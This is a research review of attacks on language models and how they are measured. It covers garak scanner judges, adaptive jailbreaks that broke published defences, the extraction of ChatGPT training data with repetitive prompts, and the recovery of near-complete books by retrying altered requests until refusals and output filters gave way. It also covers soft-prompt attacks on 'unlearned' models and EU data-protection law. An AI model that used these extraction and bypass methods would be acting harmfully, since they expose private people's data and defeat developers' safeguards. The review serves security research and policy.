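Researchers use garak too, though often for other risks. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) used 35 of its probes to test models that reason step by step before answering. Of these, 33 covered role-play jailbreaks, hidden instructions, malicious code or harmful control sequences, which left at most two for abuse or leaked data. A good garak result is therefore informative only if the report lists the probes. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) counted 33 categories of probe, most with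 one to five probes each, so some categories are tested very little.

Garak's results also depend on how it decides that an attack has worked. Most of its detectors look for fixed words or patterns. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 categories of attack on three models and had both garak's detectors and a language model, Grok-4.1, judge the same replies. The two disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 categories, and on more than half in six. Switching judges could raise or lower an attack's reported success rate by up to 33 percentage points.

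To find out which judge was right, Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, as the reference. GPT-5.2 agreed with a human annotator on 93% of a sample of 200 replies. The table shows how often each judge matched the reference.

| Category of probe | Garak's own detectors | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix (attacks like those of Zou and colleagues) | 94.9% | 100% |
| LMRC (a mixed set that includes bullying and slurs) | 79.0% | 96.3% |
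| Leak Replay (repeated training text) | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Misleading (false claims) | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| All 22 categories with frequent disagreement | 72.4% | 89.3% |

The language model was better at detecting abuse, probably because word lists ignore context, as in the CALM study. Garak's simpler detectors were better at detecting leaked text, which makes sense because a detector that has the missing words only needs to search for them, while a language model must infer whether a fluent passage is a copy. A developer testing for both harms should use a different judge for each. Using Grok-4.1 throughout added about $5 to a scan that cost roughly $15.

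The improvement here is in measurement. Erez and colleagues did not test whether developers who use garak end up with models that leak less or insult people less. Such a study would be more useful to the case for open tools than another list of companies that recommend them.

Microsoft's free tool PyRIT works much the same way, so its scores may have the same weakness. Erez and colleagues tested only garak, so the size of any such weakness in PyRIT is unknown. PyRIT can test for abuse or leaks if the tester supplies suitable prompts and a suitable judge, but its scores depend on those choices as much as on the model.

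### Defences that fit only the published attacks

A defence that works against every known attack can still fail against a new one. On Qwen, SmoothLLM more than halved the success rate of the 2023 attack but raised AutoDAN's from 47.8% to 62.2%. A developer who had tested it only against the 2023 attack would have thought it a clear improvement.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences. Most of these defences had been reported to stop almost all attacks, but the adapted attacks broke most of them more than 90% of the time. One of the 12, RPO, adds a protective instruction, tuned on existing attacks, to the prompt. The adapted attacks succeeded against it in 96% to 98% of cases. Two others, meant to stop prompt injection, let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones.

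The 12 also included three defences that train the model on known attacks, and none withstood the new attacks. DACE is more recent and was not among the 12. Its figures come from standard attack software, not from people who had studied DACE and were trying to break it, so they are probably too favourable. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) also describes defences that look strong on fixed tests but fail once an attacker can learn from the replies.

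Publishing attacks can be useful even if defenders merely learn to stop old ones. Without strong public attack methods, the 12 defences would have kept their reported near-zero failure rates, and companies might have relied on them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a claim of robustness is convincing only if someone has seriously tried to break the defence with an attack designed for it. They allowed themselves a great deal of computing power, and more than 500 people took part in a contest to supply attacks by hand. The results therefore show that the defences can fail, but give little indication of how easily an ordinary user could defeat them.

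The argument for publication is stronger for search methods than for lists of working prompts. Such lists help defenders least, because companies block the prompts quickly and a defence that stops them may not stop other attacks. Until the prompts are blocked, they are also the part of a release that most helps unskilled attackers. A search method stays useful to defenders for much longer because they can adapt it to each new defence, although skilled attackers can adapt it too.

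### Openness and staged release in 2026

Researchers still disagree about how much to release. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (January 2026) argued in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* that publication "rather than obscurity" serves the community better, because determined attackers could find the weakness independently and secrecy would only keep developers unaware of it. They released their benchmark and attack code and asked people to use them for defence. This request is not binding, since the code's MIT licence permits use for any purpose.

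Le Mercier and colleagues' attack uses short phrases that make a Mamba model lose what it read earlier. Mamba is a type of model that reads text in order and keeps a compressed memory of it. On average, seven such phrases cut a Mamba model's score for recalling information by 62%. The attack does not involve toxic output or leaked training data. The phrases are in plain English and need no access to the weights, so withholding the code would have achieved little. Publication also had a visible benefit, because they found where in the model the damage shows up and used this in later work to build a detector. The detector scored 99.3% on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, though only in a test on screening job applications.

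Yu and colleagues chose a staged release for DACE. They published the defender's weights, the training code and the test software, but not the attacker's weights. They also published a redacted collection of successful attacks, and anyone who wants the full version must sign an agreement not to misuse it.

The attacker model is worth withholding. In the same search software, its success rate was 15% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 21% on GPT-5.5, compared with 6.9% and 10% for an attacker without its training. Although handwritten jailbreaks were already in circulation, there was no public model that roughly doubled the success rate of an existing tool. Withholding it also makes defense harder, because other developers have to train a replacement to test their own models this way.

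An attacker could also train their own attack model. DACE ran on a single machine with eight data-centre graphics processors, which anyone can rent. Yu and colleagues first taught the attack model to rewrite requests, using examples prepared with a commercial model. Without this step, it still succeeded 53% of the time on four models it had not trained against, compared with 68% for the full version and 33% with no training. The released code may therefore be enough for a capable group to gain much of what the withheld weights would have provided. The agreement is an even weaker barrier, because it depends on signatories' honesty and one leaked copy would make the whole collection public.

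## Training data extracted from commercial chatbots

On 28 November 2023, Nasr and colleagues reported that they had used about $200 worth of queries and only black-box access to extract more than 10,000 passages of ChatGPT's training text, some with people's contact details. Earlier extraction studies had targeted research models such as GPT-2, or DeepMind's in-house chatbot, but ChatGPT was a commercial product with safety training and about 100 million weekly users. In January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues published a test of longer texts, in which one commercial model reproduced almost all of a *Harry Potter* novel.

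### What $200 of queries recovered

Chatbots are hard to test for memorisation because they answer a message instead of continuing it. Nasr and colleagues first gave ChatGPT random snippets of web text and asked it to continue them. Only 0.02% of the tokens it produced were part of a copied passage of 50 tokens or more, a lower rate than that of any model they tested without chat training. The rate was 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a closely related OpenAI model that continues text.

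The researchers then found that a highly repetitive prompt could make ChatGPT drop its conversational style. The output was often nonsense, but some of it was web text copied word for word. ChatGPT produced training text about 150 times as often as before. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the team's summary for general readers, reports that copied passages made up more than 5% of the output in the most effective set-up.

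Nobody knows exactly why this worked. The team's best guess is that long repetition has a similar effect to the marker that separates documents in training text. A model learns to ignore text before the marker, because the next document is usually unrelated. In LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, long repetition pushed part of the model's internal state towards the one that a similar marker produces. A chatbot in that state might behave as if the conversation were over and start reproducing a random web page. But LLaMA did not output training text when this happened, so the explanation is incomplete.

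OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the team needed a substitute to check the outputs against. They combined four public collections of training text, nine terabytes in total, and built a sorted index that a computer can search much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. This method misses anything in OpenAI's data that the substitute lacks. The team searched the web by hand for 494 of the outputs and found 150, while the index had matched only 70.

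To measure leaks of personal data, the researchers searched 15,000 ChatGPT outputs for apparent phone numbers, addresses and similar details, and checked them against the index. Memorised personal data appeared in 16.9% of the outputs. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal data, 85.8% really did. By comparison, only about one in six of the phone numbers from DeepMind's chatbot had been in its training data, so ChatGPT's leaks were far more useful to a stranger seeking personal data.

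The 16.9% is a share of outputs and amounts to about 2,500 of them, but the paper reports recovering the details of "dozens of individuals". The search also counted web addresses and social media accounts, which may explain part of the difference. The longest passage recovered, at just over 4,000 characters, was a website's terms of service. Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, describes almost everything the team recovered as boilerplate that appears in many places online.

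An attacker using this method couldn't choose whose details came out, but other researchers did target a group. Oman Observer's *How strangers got my email from ChatGPT* (2024), reprinted from the *New York Times*, describes how a team that included Rui Zhu, a doctoral candidate at Indiana University, got email addresses for more than 30 *Times* employees from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The list included both business and personal addresses. The personal ones are better evidence of memorisation, because people can often guess a business address from a name and an employer.

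Nasr and colleagues also estimated how much more text a richer attacker could extract. They used the Good–Turing rule, which in its simplest form is

P(next memorised passage is new) ≈ N₁ / N

The ratio N₁/N estimates the chance that the next find will be new, where N₁ is the number of passages found exactly once and N is the total number of finds, counting repeats. ChatGPT had produced 93% of the recovered passages once and 4% twice. If it produced each of the other 3% five times, then every 100 different passages took 93 + 8 + 15 = 116 finds, and the chance was 93/116, or about 80%. Spending more would therefore have continued to yield new text.

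With a refined version of the rule, the team estimated the total at no less than 1.5 million different 50-token sequences. They suspected the true figure was in the hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text. This is only an informed guess, because it assumes ChatGPT would behave like GPT-Neo 6B, an open model they could query far more heavily.

### How safety training hid the memorisation

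The team then checked whether the standard test would have found the passages they knew ChatGPT had memorised. They took the 1,000 longest, gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each, and compared its reply with the missing part. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of the passages exactly, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct completed 75%. Both models had evidently memorised the same text early in their training, and ChatGPT's later training had mostly made it harder to extract.

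A developer who ran the standard test on ChatGPT before release would have had good reason to think it was safe. Users hadn't noticed the problem either, although the team estimated they had spent more than a billion hours using ChatGPT.

The researchers recommend testing the *base model*, the model before safety training, as well as the finished product. Testing the base model for leaks shows the developer what an attacker could get if the safety training failed. Testing it for toxic output is of limited use, because safety training is meant to stop such output. Outsiders usually can't test the base model of a commercial chatbot. OpenAI, for example, never released the one behind ChatGPT.

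*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the team's extended conference study, describes two attacks that undo safety training and recover thousands of training passages. One of the researchers, Cooper (2026), explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, a later critique of work in this field, that the second attack is fine-tuning. OpenAI let customers train their own copy of ChatGPT on new examples. The team used this service to weaken the safety training, and the altered copy then reproduced pieces of *New York Times* articles that ChatGPT had memorised.

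Ordinary users never use such a copy, so this is better evidence of what the weights contain than of what the public is likely to see. But if a company sells fine-tuning, a paying customer may be able to remove the protection.

### Blocking a prompt without removing the flaw

One of the researchers noticed ChatGPT's odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on a different paper. On 31 July the team realised that the text ChatGPT produced was training data. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and waited 90 days, a customary period in software security, before publishing. By early August, other people had noticed the same behaviour without recognising the text as training data, so waiting longer might not have kept the method secret.

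A company can block this attack fairly easily by filtering out repetitive prompts or training the model to refuse them. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* describes this as patching an *exploit*, a particular way of taking advantage of a flaw, without fixing the *vulnerability*, the flaw itself. The vulnerability was that ChatGPT had memorised a large amount of text, and some prompts could defeat the training that kept it from reciting that text. The text is still in the weights after the patch, and a very different prompt may extract it.

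Removing the flaw means changing what the model memorises, which deleting duplicates from the training data doesn't always do. Nasr and colleagues tested two versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The version trained on deduplicated data produced copied text slightly more often, at 0.596% of tokens against 0.548%. They attributed this to coarse deduplication, which fits the later finding that near-copies also promote memorisation.

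In 2023, the researchers behind the ChatGPT attack believed that it worked on no other commercial model they had tried. Google has since used the attack to test its own models. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), repetitive prompts made the Gemini 2.5 models abandon their normal style about 59% of the time, and roughly 0.2% of the resulting text matched training data. Google saw no personal information in the outputs it classed as memorised.

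Publication clearly helped here, because Google could measure a weakness that standard tests had missed in ChatGPT. But the test covers only one way of extracting memorised text. Within weeks of the report, researchers got Gemini 2.5 Pro to reproduce three-quarters of a novel by asking it to continue from the opening.

### Whole books from commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues ran that experiment between mid-August and mid-September 2025, testing Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 on thirteen books. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening and asked for the rest. If the reply roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more without supplying further text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away. The other two refused at first, so the team sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked.

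A model that recites hundreds of pages will make small slips, so a test for exact copies would be too strict. The team instead measured *near-verbatim recall*:

near-verbatim recall = words in long matching blocks ÷ words in the whole book

Software lines up the output with the book and marks each stretch of identical words. It joins stretches that are no more than two words apart and discards anything still shorter than 20 words. Then it joins the remaining stretches across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100 words. The words in the gaps don't count.

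Suppose a model reproduces 60 words of a 1,000-word story correctly, changes one, and gets the next 50 right. Those two stretches form a block of 110 words. A stretch of 40 correct words much later is too short to count, so the recall is 110/1,000, or 11%. This measure is cautious because the minimum block is more than twice as long as the usual standard of 50 tokens, or about 38 words.

The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers only the requests to continue.

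| Model | Altered requests needed | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The team warns against ranking the models by such figures, because it adjusted the settings separately for each model and each figure comes from a single run. *Harry Potter* was also unusual, as most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced over 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright in the United States. Even a small percentage can be a lot of text. For example, the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced is about 3,700 words.

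GPT-4.1's figure was only 4.0% mainly because the model began refusing at the end of the first chapter. The team recovered more text when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals. As with ChatGPT in 2023, a refusal was poor evidence that the model had not memorised the text.

As a control, the team tested the models on a novel published on 31 July 2025, after developers had collected the training data for all four. None of the models could continue it, which suggests that the long matches came from memorized text rather than skilful guessing.

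### Output filters and the 90-day wait

A company can also use an *output filter*, software that withholds a reply if it copies protected text. In early runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's service stopped returning text after a while and pointed to a page about its safeguards against reciting copyrighted material. The team found settings that mostly avoided this, and they avoided refusals from Claude 3.7 Sonnet by changing the length of the replies.

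Personal data are harder to filter than text copied from novels. A filter can match thousands of words in a copied chapter, but a phone number has only about ten digits, and the digits don't show whether it belongs to a hospital or a private person. A filter that blocked every phone number would also block helplines that users need.

Ahmed and colleagues notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September 2025 and said they would wait 90 days before publishing. All except xAI acknowledged the notice. By 29 November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, though the team does not say its notice was the reason. When the wait ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some systems. The team published in January 2026.

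The wait gave the companies time to act, but some of the weakness remained. Publishing anyway seems defensible for novels, because there are easier and cheaper ways to get a book than paying $120 for an imperfect copy. The team also withheld the long outputs from copyrighted books and released full comparisons only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are in the public domain. If the same method had recovered medical records, the remaining weakness would have been a much stronger reason to delay.

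### What books can show about personal data

The book tests show that commercial models store long texts and that their safeguards don't reliably stop them from reproducing those texts. The tests give little idea of how often a model will leak a private person's details. Popular novels are quoted and copied all over the web, whereas a home address may appear on one page. The team also chose mostly books that an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorised, which makes high extraction rates more likely. A tester who has the novel can also supply its opening words and check every word of the reply, which an attacker seeking a stranger's phone number usually can't do.

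All four models failed at the first step on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel and one of the thirteen books tested, even though it was in the same widely used collection of pirated books as the others. The companies don't disclose their training data, so the models may never have trained on the novel, or they may have trained on it but memorised too little for the test to detect.

Rare text can still leak. GPT-2 reproduced usernames that appeared in a single training document, and Nasr and colleagues found real contact details in ChatGPT's output without targeting specific people. Their count of personal data is therefore more relevant to privacy than the recall of any novel. Carlini gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on patient data and releases it. ChatGPT mostly reproduced boilerplate, but that matters little for the hospital, whose model could reproduce patient records.

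### Matches too short to prove anything

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper argues that the measurement behind this figure is invalid. Cooper co-wrote the ChatGPT and *Harry Potter* studies and devised competing measures, and so is not a neutral critic, but readers can check the main objections against the 2026 paper's method.

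The method divides a book into excerpts, gives the model a detailed plot summary of each, and collects 100 attempts to write each excerpt. Any run of five or more words that matches any part of the book counts as memorised, apart from phrases already in the prompt. A book with 300 excerpts produces 30,000 attempts, or about 100 times as much text as the book contains, so some five-word matches are bound to occur by chance.

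A capable model may also rebuild a sentence from the summary if it mentions the characters, the place and the order of events. The paper removes a matching phrase only where five consecutive words also appear in the prompt, so it can still count such a sentence as memorised.

Cooper points out that in 24 of the paper's 243 results, between 20% and 51% of a book counted as memorised even though no single attempt matched its excerpt for more than 20 words. The paper has no test on books published after the models were trained, which would have shown how high the score can go without memorisation. It describes extraction from a model fine-tuned on invented stories as near zero, but that model scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*.

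Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text and that the paper's longest matches, up to about 460 words, are genuine, but objects to the headline percentage. Privacy tests can go wrong in the same way. If a prompt contains a person's name, employer and town, a model may put together a correct work address that it never memorised.

Cooper went public because people involved in current or planned lawsuits wanted to cite the paper. Those people would need to show more than memorisation. Copyright cases also consider *market substitution*, which means that a copy is good enough for people to use instead of the original. By Cooper's estimate, the experiments on GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, and they produced scattered fragments that nobody could put in order without owning the books.

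### Extraction as evidence in court

The *New York Times* sued Microsoft and OpenAI on 27 December 2023 and attached *One Hundred Examples of GPT-4 Memorizing Content from The New York Times* (2023). For each example, the newspaper gave GPT-4 the first part of an article, and GPT-4 continued with long passages identical to the rest. In a February 2024 court filing, OpenAI accused the newspaper of paying someone to hack its products.

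The method in that exhibit is essentially the standard test for memorised text, so "hacking" describes it poorly. The complaint that the results were unrepresentative has more merit. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024) found that models had memorised the articles in the lawsuit significantly more than a comparison sample of news articles. Someone trying to avoid the newspaper's paywall would also not normally have the first part of the article to paste in. The exhibit is good evidence that GPT-4 memorised those articles, but it does little to show that readers use ChatGPT to replace the newspaper.

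Records of real conversations could help settle that question. The case is now part of a group of 16 lawsuits in New York. IBTimes UK's *Researchers Challenge OpenAI Defence After Claiming ChatGPT Can Output Near-Verbatim Copies* reports that on 5 January 2026 a judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. These records may show how often people receive copied articles without trying to extract them. They may also contain things users told ChatGPT in confidence, and removing names doesn't always make such text anonymous.

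Evidence of extraction has mattered in other American cases. In 2025, judges in lawsuits against Anthropic and Meta held that training a model can be *fair use*, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Ahmed and colleagues point out that both judges noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the models could output substantial copies of their books.

Carlini warns that lawyers on both sides misread privacy research. Some people cite the roughly 600 passages recovered from GPT-2 as if they were everything a modern model memorises. In a case about GitHub's Copilot programming assistant, the court gave little weight to a study of memorisation because it didn't concern the plaintiffs' own code. Carlini, who led the study, agreed with the court.

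In 2025, a Munich court gave memorisation more weight in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a dispute over song lyrics. It held that both the text memorised in the model and the output can be infringing copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, had obtained the lyrics with simple prompts. OpenAI appealed, and the appeal was still pending in January 2026.

At the end of July 2026, the same court ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American AI music company. The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports that the court barred Suno from producing close imitations of six well-known German songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges had heard research on extraction and compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music in an imperfect, compressed form. A British court had taken the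 opposite view in a case about an image generator.

If the Munich court's reasoning survives appeal, an output filter won't be enough to comply. A filter can stop a chatbot from reproducing a song, but it leaves the copy in the weights. The developer would have to prevent the model from memorising the song or remove the copy afterwards.

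## Attacks used to check whether personal data have been removed

If a chatbot has memorised somebody's home address, the surest remedy is to delete the address from the training data and retrain the model from scratch, but that costs far too much to do for one person. *Machine unlearning* is a cheaper alternative, in which the developer alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The developer and any regulator handling a complaint then need to know whether this worked. They can't look the address up in the model's weights, which are billions of unlabelled numbers, so they have to try to extract it, as an attacker would.

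### Why one question is a weak test

For a training method A, a dataset D and a part F that the developer wants to remove, the aim is

unlearned model ≈ A(D without F)

Nobody should be able to tell the altered model from one that never trained on F. The common methods only approximate this. *Gradient ascent* reverses training on F, so each step makes the model worse at predicting it. *Gradient difference* also continues ordinary training on other data to preserve the model's other abilities. Both methods make the unwanted text less likely, but neither guarantees that the information has been removed from the weights.

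The obvious check is to ask the model about the deleted facts. A wrong answer may mean that the information is gone, or only that the model has learned not to give it. ChatGPT's safety training similarly hid memorised text.

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, argue that a model which has unlearned something sensitive should not reveal it even after many attempts. They count a fact as recovered if the correct answer appears in at least one of n attempts, usually 20. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, then

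P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5% and n = 20, this is about 64%. A tester who asked only once would miss the leak 19 times out of 20.

### What attacks recovered from "unlearned" models

Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. They used GPT-4 to write 55 questions with simple answers and checked them by hand.

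Their attack requires white-box access. The attacker feeds the model a *soft prompt*, made of embeddings that need not match any real token, instead of words. The researchers used gradients to adjust the embeddings until the model was likely to begin its reply agreeably, then let it continue. This target opening did not contain the answer, so the answer had to come from the model.

| Model and test | Questions answered correctly |
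|---|---|
| Original model, asked once | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, asked once | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, 100 randomly varied answers | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, best soft prompt | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, soft prompt and varied answers together | 38.2% |

Under attack, the unlearned model answered 17 of the 55 questions correctly, nearly as many as the original model's 19. When asked each question only once, it got about two right, and a regulator might have concluded from that result that the books had been removed.

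Asking the same question 100 times recovered almost as much as the soft prompt did, and it doesn't require access to the model's weights. The main weakness of testing with a plain question may be that testers ask it only once.

The comparison with the original model is too generous to the attack, however. The original had one try at each question, while the attacked model had 20 or more. The combined attack even beat the original, which suggests that some of the gain came from having more chances. With 100 tries, a model might also name the right character by luck. The best control would be a model that had never trained on the books, with the same number of tries:

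remaining knowledge ≈ success on the unlearned model − success on a model that never saw the data

The main results include no such control. One is needed because a strong search can produce text that a model never memorised, as Cooper and colleagues showed. Schwinn and colleagues ruled out one version of this problem. They tuned a soft prompt on a quarter of the questions and tried it on the rest, where it still recovered 28.6%. The prompt can't have contained the answers to those remaining questions, because it had not been tuned on them.

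A model processes text through a stack of layers and normally produces tokens only from the last one. The attack recovered more information when the researchers also read tokens from earlier layers, so the unlearning may have suppressed some facts only in the later layers. Longer soft prompts did worse than short ones, apparently because they fitted the agreeable opening too closely, so an auditor who tried only the longest prompts would have underestimated how much information remained.

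In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on invented facts and then made it unlearn 1% of them. They scored its answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct answers. Answers to direct questions scored 0.28 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 0.26 after unlearning by gradient difference, and soft prompts raised both scores to about 0.5. The model could have learned these facts only from the fine-tuning, but ordinary words that any fluent answer would contain also raise the score.

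These were small models and early unlearning methods, so the percentages may not apply to newer models or methods. But a developer who reports successful unlearning after a single round of questions has not ruled out the same failure.

### Older and smaller versions of the same model

Removing an address from a company's newest model does not remove it from last year's model, or from the smaller one the company sells at a lower price. More, Ganesh and Farnadi (2024), in *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, measured how much an attacker gains by combining such versions. They count a passage as extractable if any available model reproduces it from any variation of the prompt:

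extractable(x) = 1 if Gᵢ(Fⱼ(p)) = x for at least one model Gᵢ and one variation Fⱼ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a large model reproduces the first six of ten passages, and a small one reproduces the first, second and seventh. The large model is worse for privacy, but an attacker who can use both models can recover seven passages.

The researchers used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the training data and *checkpoints* (copies of the models saved at intervals during training). They took 100,000 passages that every tested checkpoint had already been trained on. Their standard set-up was the usual test for memorised text, with a 50-token prefix.

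Longer prompts generally extracted more text, but some passages came out only with shorter ones. Small changes to the prompt raised the total extracted by more than 20%. Removing or masking words inside the prompt greatly reduced extraction, while adding random characters in front reduced it less and sometimes extracted new passages. Combining checkpoints extracted over 50% more than the best single checkpoint. Combining two kinds of variation, such as model size and prompt length, extracted two to three times as much as the standard set-up, and 1.5 to 2 times as much as varying only one. Adding a third kind extracted still more, but the further gain was smaller.

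Removing duplicates from the training data lowered these rates but did not change the pattern. The combined attack extracted about as much from models trained on the deduplicated data as the best single attack did from the original models. A developer who measured the benefit of deduplication with a single attack would therefore be overconfident.

More and colleagues used software to find 2,000 personal details in Pythia's training text. They cut each sentence just before the detail and counted a success if the model produced the detail within the next 100 tokens.

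| Models available to the attacker | Personal details recovered |
|---|---|
| The best single model | 22.16% |
| Models of several sizes | 30.97% |
| Checkpoints from several points in training | 33.07% |

These rates are far higher than an outsider could expect, because the tester supplied the true text before each detail. A person's name can also be easy to guess from the surrounding sentence, and each extra model adds another chance to guess. The test did not include a comparison with text that Pythia had never seen, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from memorisation.

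Companies seldom release checkpoints from the middle of training. More and colleagues use them as a stand-in for regular model updates, noting that ChatGPT had already had eight major versions. The comparison is imperfect because a new version may be trained on different data. The journal version of *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* adds a case study in which the stronger attacker also outperformed earlier ones on closed-source models.

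The study also helps people who suspect that a developer trained on their writing without permission. They can compare how a model handles their published text with how it handles similar text they never published. Varying the length of the prompts gave stronger evidence from fewer texts, which is useful because few people have much unpublished writing. Combining checkpoints did not have a similar benefit.

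More recent tests cover larger models but fewer types of attack. Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3, for example, do not show what an attacker could extract by combining several versions of a model.

### When EU law treats a model as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people object to a company's use of their personal data and, in many circumstances, have the data erased. These rights don't apply to anonymous information. If a model is legally anonymous, nobody can demand erasure from its weights, so developers have a strong incentive to claim that their models are anonymous.

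In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the legal definition of personal data. The question went to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answered no, and said that authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

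- someone extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model
- someone obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident

The opinion requires the likelihood to be "insignificant" but gives no numerical threshold. The standard applies to every person in the training data, so a low average likelihood is not enough.

Authorities have to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. They may therefore expect tougher tests for a public model than for one that only a company's employees can use. A model designed to supply personal data from its training set cannot count as anonymous.

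The developer has to provide the evidence. An authority can ask how the developer chose its sources and filtered out personal data, whether it used differential privacy, and how it stops the model from leaking personal data in its replies. It can also ask who attacked the model, when, how thoroughly and with what results. If the authority can't confirm that the safeguards worked, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

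Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest. The list includes methods for reducing overfitting, but two standard ones failed to stop extraction in the *Secret Sharer* experiments. The EDPB says that no item on the list is conclusive, and that passing tests against well-known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks.

The suggested tests cover more than copied text. *Membership inference* tests whether a particular text was in the training data, and *attribute inference* tries to deduce sensitive information from the model. Smith and colleagues explain why membership inference can be harmful even when the attacker already has the text. For example, the fact that a hospital's model was trained on a certain medical note can by itself reveal something about the patient. A model that never repeats the note after unlearning could still fail a membership inference test.

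The opinion's footnotes cite the attacks on GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Without published attacks, authorities would have had less reason to doubt that models are anonymous and would have known less about how to check.

Developers have a strong incentive to show that their models are anonymous. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR would not apply to the model's later use, provided that use involves no personal data. If personal data remain in the model, another company that wants to use it should first check whether the developer trained it unlawfully. Customers therefore also have a reason to ask for the results of tests for personal data.

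### The view that models do not store personal data

The Irish authority told the EDPB that national regulators had no common position on these questions. One argument against treating a model as personal data is that its weights hold no record for each person that a company could look up, correct or delete, only numbers that make some tokens more likely to follow others. On this view, personal data appear when the model generates a reply, so the law should regulate the reply, not the weights. It would also be odd to say that a company "holds" a phone number that nobody can find without already knowing most of the page it came from.

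The EDPB accepts that models usually don't contain separate records, but it doesn't accept that this makes them anonymous. Information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it, and software may still be able to recover it. A compressed medical record, for example, contains no readable sentences but is not anonymous. The extraction studies support the EDPB's position for text that a model has memorised.

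The opposing view is more convincing for text the model has not memorised. Most of the phone numbers that DeepMind's chatbot produced were not in its training data, and a made-up number is not evidence that the weights contain a real one. An extraction test can distinguish memorised text from made-up text, but a rule that covered either every model or none could not.

### Proposed changes to EU law

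The European Commission has proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would loosen several of these rules. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data to exclude some *pseudonymised* data, in which codes replace names. The member states announced their own position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they would keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. If the final law keeps that definition, the legal basis of the EDPB's test should remain in place.

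Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the member states would also let companies train on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", a legal ground already in the GDPR. People would keep the right to object. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the member states.

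The campaign group noyb takes a harsher view of the text, arguing in *AI* (2026) that the wording would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful and that the safeguards merely repeat existing duties. If noyb is right, developers would have less need to prove that their models are anonymous, because they could lawfully keep personal data in them. They would still need extraction tests to show that they had honoured a successful objection.

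In a passage quoted in *EU simplification agenda*, the Commission's proposal says that personal data "may in some instances be retained" in a model. The proposal also includes an exception for sensitive data, such as health information, that remain after a developer has tried to exclude them. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that a company could keep these data if removing them would take disproportionate effort. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, the company would then have to protect the data and keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The same commentary criticizes how little practical guidance there is on erasing data from a trained model.

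Under this exception, an auditor would mainly need to test the outputs, since the law would accept that the data were still in the weights. That might work for a chatbot whose developer controls access. But a developer probably could not publish a model's weights and still keep the data from third parties, given how much soft prompts can recover.

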